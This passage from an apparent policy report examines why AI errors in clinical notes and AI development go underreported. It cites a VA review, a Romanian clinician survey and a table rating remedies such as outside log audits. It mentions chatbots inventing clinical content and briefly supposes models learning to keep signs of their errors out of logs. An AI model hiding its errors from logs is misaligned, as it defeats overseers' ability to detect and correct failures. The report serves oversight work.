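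The chatbots very likely made some errors. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented material, and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. At that rate, 100 notes of 20 sentences would contain about 13 serious inventions. The VA's tools may do better or worse, and doctors probably correct many errors before they do harm. The reporting form, however, had no category for AI, and a safety manager might classify a case by what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, without knowing that a chatbot had written the note. The VA has since agreed to add a category and train staff to recognise AI errors, with a target date of April 2027.

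Using AI to help write medical notes could also make chart review, the method medicine uses to measure underreporting, less reliable. If a chatbot leaves an important symptom out of the chart, a reviewer may not find the harm either. The VA can't tell which notes AI helped write.

Clinicians do notice AI errors. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 people in a Romanian hospital network, 43 of whom had witnessed an AI error or near miss. On average, nurses rated their confidence in disclosing such an error at 2.8 out of 5 and their access to reporting channels at 2.6, while legal and compliance staff gave 3.8 and 3.6. People who knew more about the liability rules were more confident, even among people in the same role. The survey used a convenience sample with only 11 legal staff, and it didn't measure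 how many of the errors were reported. Still, the results suggest that the people closest to patients are the least sure how to report an AI failure.

People who don't file a report may tell someone informally instead. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey about electronic medical records, Swiss physicians preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems rather than contact the IT department or use the formal reporting system. Engineers at the space centre did much the same. In both places people were fairly candid, but their employers had few records to learn from.

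### Which remedies are likely to work for AI

The ratings below are based on whether each remedy is likely to reveal more AI failures, not on whether it is fair or kind to staff.

| Remedy | Move to AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks of records | Well supported | They don't rely on confession, and they have already found problems at OpenAI |
| Clear definitions and replies to reports | Plausible | Hospital staff often fail to recognise reportable events, and the VA's form had no AI category |
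| Confidential reports to a body that can't punish | Plausible | This worked in aviation without patients or insurers, but a small AI team is easy to identify |
| Immunity for honest mistakes | Plausible for staff | Engineers can fear dismissal as nurses do, but its separate effect is unproven even in aviation |
| Safe harbours for red-teamers | Plausible | Software security is a close match, but one company's promise doesn't bind others |
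| Blameless postmortems | Plausible | They suit engineers, but they start only after someone knows of the failure |
| Compulsory reporting | Plausible | Companies do report device failures, but often incompletely, and hospitals miss most reportable harm |
| Disclosure with compensation | Plausible for businesses with known customers, doubtful for developers | One model failure can create thousands of claims |
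| Apology laws | Doubtful | They did not clearly reduce lawsuits even against doctors |
| Peer support | Doubtful | Nobody has shown that it increases reports in hospitals |

Outside checks get the highest rating because some of the evidence comes from AI companies. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found training runs that OpenAI was not monitoring, and OpenAI searched its own logs and found enough cases to notify more than 100 organisations. Because OpenAI ran the search itself, this is evidence that logs can reveal hidden failures, but not that outsiders will get to see them. The rating would fall if developers refused access, or if models learned to keep signs of their errors out of the logs.

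It is hardest to judge how far the evidence on compensation applies. A clinic that reads scans with a model bought from a supplier has patients, licensed staff and probably an insurer, so the Michigan and Massachusetts results may apply to it almost unchanged. But it would also need a contract that requires the supplier to hand over its records and share the cost of compensation. Without those records, the clinic might have to apologise for an error it couldn't explain.
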